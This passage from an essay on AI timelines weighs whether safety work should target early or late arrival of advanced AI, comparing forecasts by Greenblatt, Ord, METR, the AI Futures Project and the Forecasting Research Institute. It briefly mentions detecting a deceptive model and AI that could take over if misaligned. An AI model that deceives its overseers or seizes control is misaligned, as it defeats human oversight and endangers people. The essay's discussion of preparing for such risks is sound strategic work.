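Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, accepted broad timelines in a reply to the essay but said most people should still focus on early arrival. He put the chance of full automation of AI research at "maybe 25%" within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thinks early scenarios offer more leverage because they are more dangerous and more neglected, and because it's easier to design something useful for a world that still resembles the present one.

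His other reason is that work aimed at early arrival transfers well if AI comes late, but the reverse is less true. A method for catching a deceptive model next year may still be useful in 2035, whereas a training course for schoolchildren won't help if AI arrives in 2028.

The choice between a project aimed at early AI and one aimed at late AI can depend on how much good each would do if AI arrived at the other time. Suppose the early project does 10 units of good if AI comes early, and the late project does 8 if it comes late and 1 if it comes early. If the early project does no good when AI comes late, it is the better choice only when the probability of early arrival is above 47%. If it does 4 units of good when AI comes late, the threshold falls to 31%. If "early" means within five years, Greenblatt's 50% is above both thresholds and Ord's 20% is below both, although they forecast different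 milestones.

Technical tools and people's skills probably transfer best, and anything that depends on who holds office probably transfers worst. Haste can also do harm. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies use the same urgency to justify pushing the technology forward.

The counterargument Greenblatt found most persuasive is close to the Forethought position. It is that much of the work should go to improving futures without an AI takeover, and that this work has more leverage if advanced AI arrives later. He disagreed with both claims but was very uncertain.

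People can also agree on the probabilities and still do different things. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that staff at AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very early arrival, because they can already affect what happens, and that high-school students should plan for later dates, when they will have experience and perhaps influence. Work on US policy is useful across nearly all timelines, while Chinese domestic policy and the policies of middle powers matter more if advanced AI arrives later.

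Delaney also shows that the overall level of danger can favor preparing for either an early or a late arrival. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the remaining risk to come from a surprisingly early arrival, and should prepare for that. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain if AI comes soon may do better to work on the later scenarios, where success is possible.

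Delaney suggests planning for the date by which one thinks advanced AI has roughly a 30% chance of having arrived, but calls this rule very simplistic. The date would be about 2029 on Greenblatt's forecast and 2033 on Ord's. The rule is reasonable for one person choosing one date, but a whole field can plan for several.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive moved much earlier in November. METR, which had found AI progress at Anthropic running at about twice its historical rate, also guessed that AI itself caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project then moved their own forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, their colleague Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They all now expect one in 2027 unless developers deliberately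 slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both AI and human researchers.

They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. If they are right, Ord's five-year book keeps at most 35% to 65% of its value, and probably far less.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, draws the most drastic conclusion for allocation. He puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 without a slowdown, and thinks most nontechnical safety workers are pursuing plans that are unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. He would have them press AI companies to slow down or pause, or lobby California to make the companies do so. He would have them lobby Congress and the White House too if there were an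 incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

Some of the evidence for such a large change of plan is weak. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasoning that changed so many forecasts.

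Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first endorsed METR's findings but later grew doubtful. His earlier analysis had relied on AI making Anthropic's researchers about seven times as fast. He calculates that the company would then rather fire 98% of them than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of their colleagues, which he thinks implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. He also suspects that Anthropic simply gave its researchers more computing power for experiments.

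His most important objection is that automating AI research is different from achieving superintelligence. An AI with superhuman skill at AI research might still need data about hospitals or factories that it can't produce by running experiments on computers. METR's report has no evidence on how long collecting that data would take.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey taken in April and May, gives much later dates. Respondents estimated when most of the survey's panel would agree that a commercial AI system beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records.

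Those dates are conditional on it happening before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, the chance of it happening by 2050 is only 80% × 50% = 40%. The dates are also for when the panel will agree that it has happened, which could be well after the first such system goes on sale.

Similar forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most and experts underestimated it less. In December 2024, AI researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute panel expected AI to manage software tasks of about three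 and a half hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. A model had already passed the three-hour mark when the survey closed.

This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it's hard to say by how much. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and GDP so far, which is relevant because the panel's question is about AI doing whole jobs cheaply.

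| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Jurkovic | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 |
| Greenblatt | 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 |
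| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at affordable cost | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

More than one of these forecasts could be right. AI might automate AI research in 2028 and still need many years to beat a good lawyer or accountant at an acceptable price. The relevant date also depends on the work. People working on alignment need results before AI can take over. People preparing for mass unemployment have until AI can do most jobs cheaply, which may be later, though a superhuman AI researcher could shorten the gap.

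Forecasts also shift back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters and shows that nearly all who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, while all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A foundation that rebuilt its programme after each change would have dropped its slow projects and restarted them within two years. Ord's forecast has been steadier, and in an interview with Wiblin he kept his median at 2038, though he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

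Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He rejects any plan that assumes the decisive events will come after 2027, and any plan that would fail if they did. Few projects meet both conditions on their own, but a foundation can meet them by funding several. For example, it could fund pressure on AI companies this winter while continuing to train the people who would staff an inspectorate in 2031.

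A successful slowdown would change the allocation by giving the slower work more time. But it might not bring the other benefits that Taylor and MacAskill expect from later arrival. They expect a late transition to be gentler partly because AI would have proved harder to improve. If governments paused AI that was about to improve rapidly, it could still improve rapidly when they lifted the pause.
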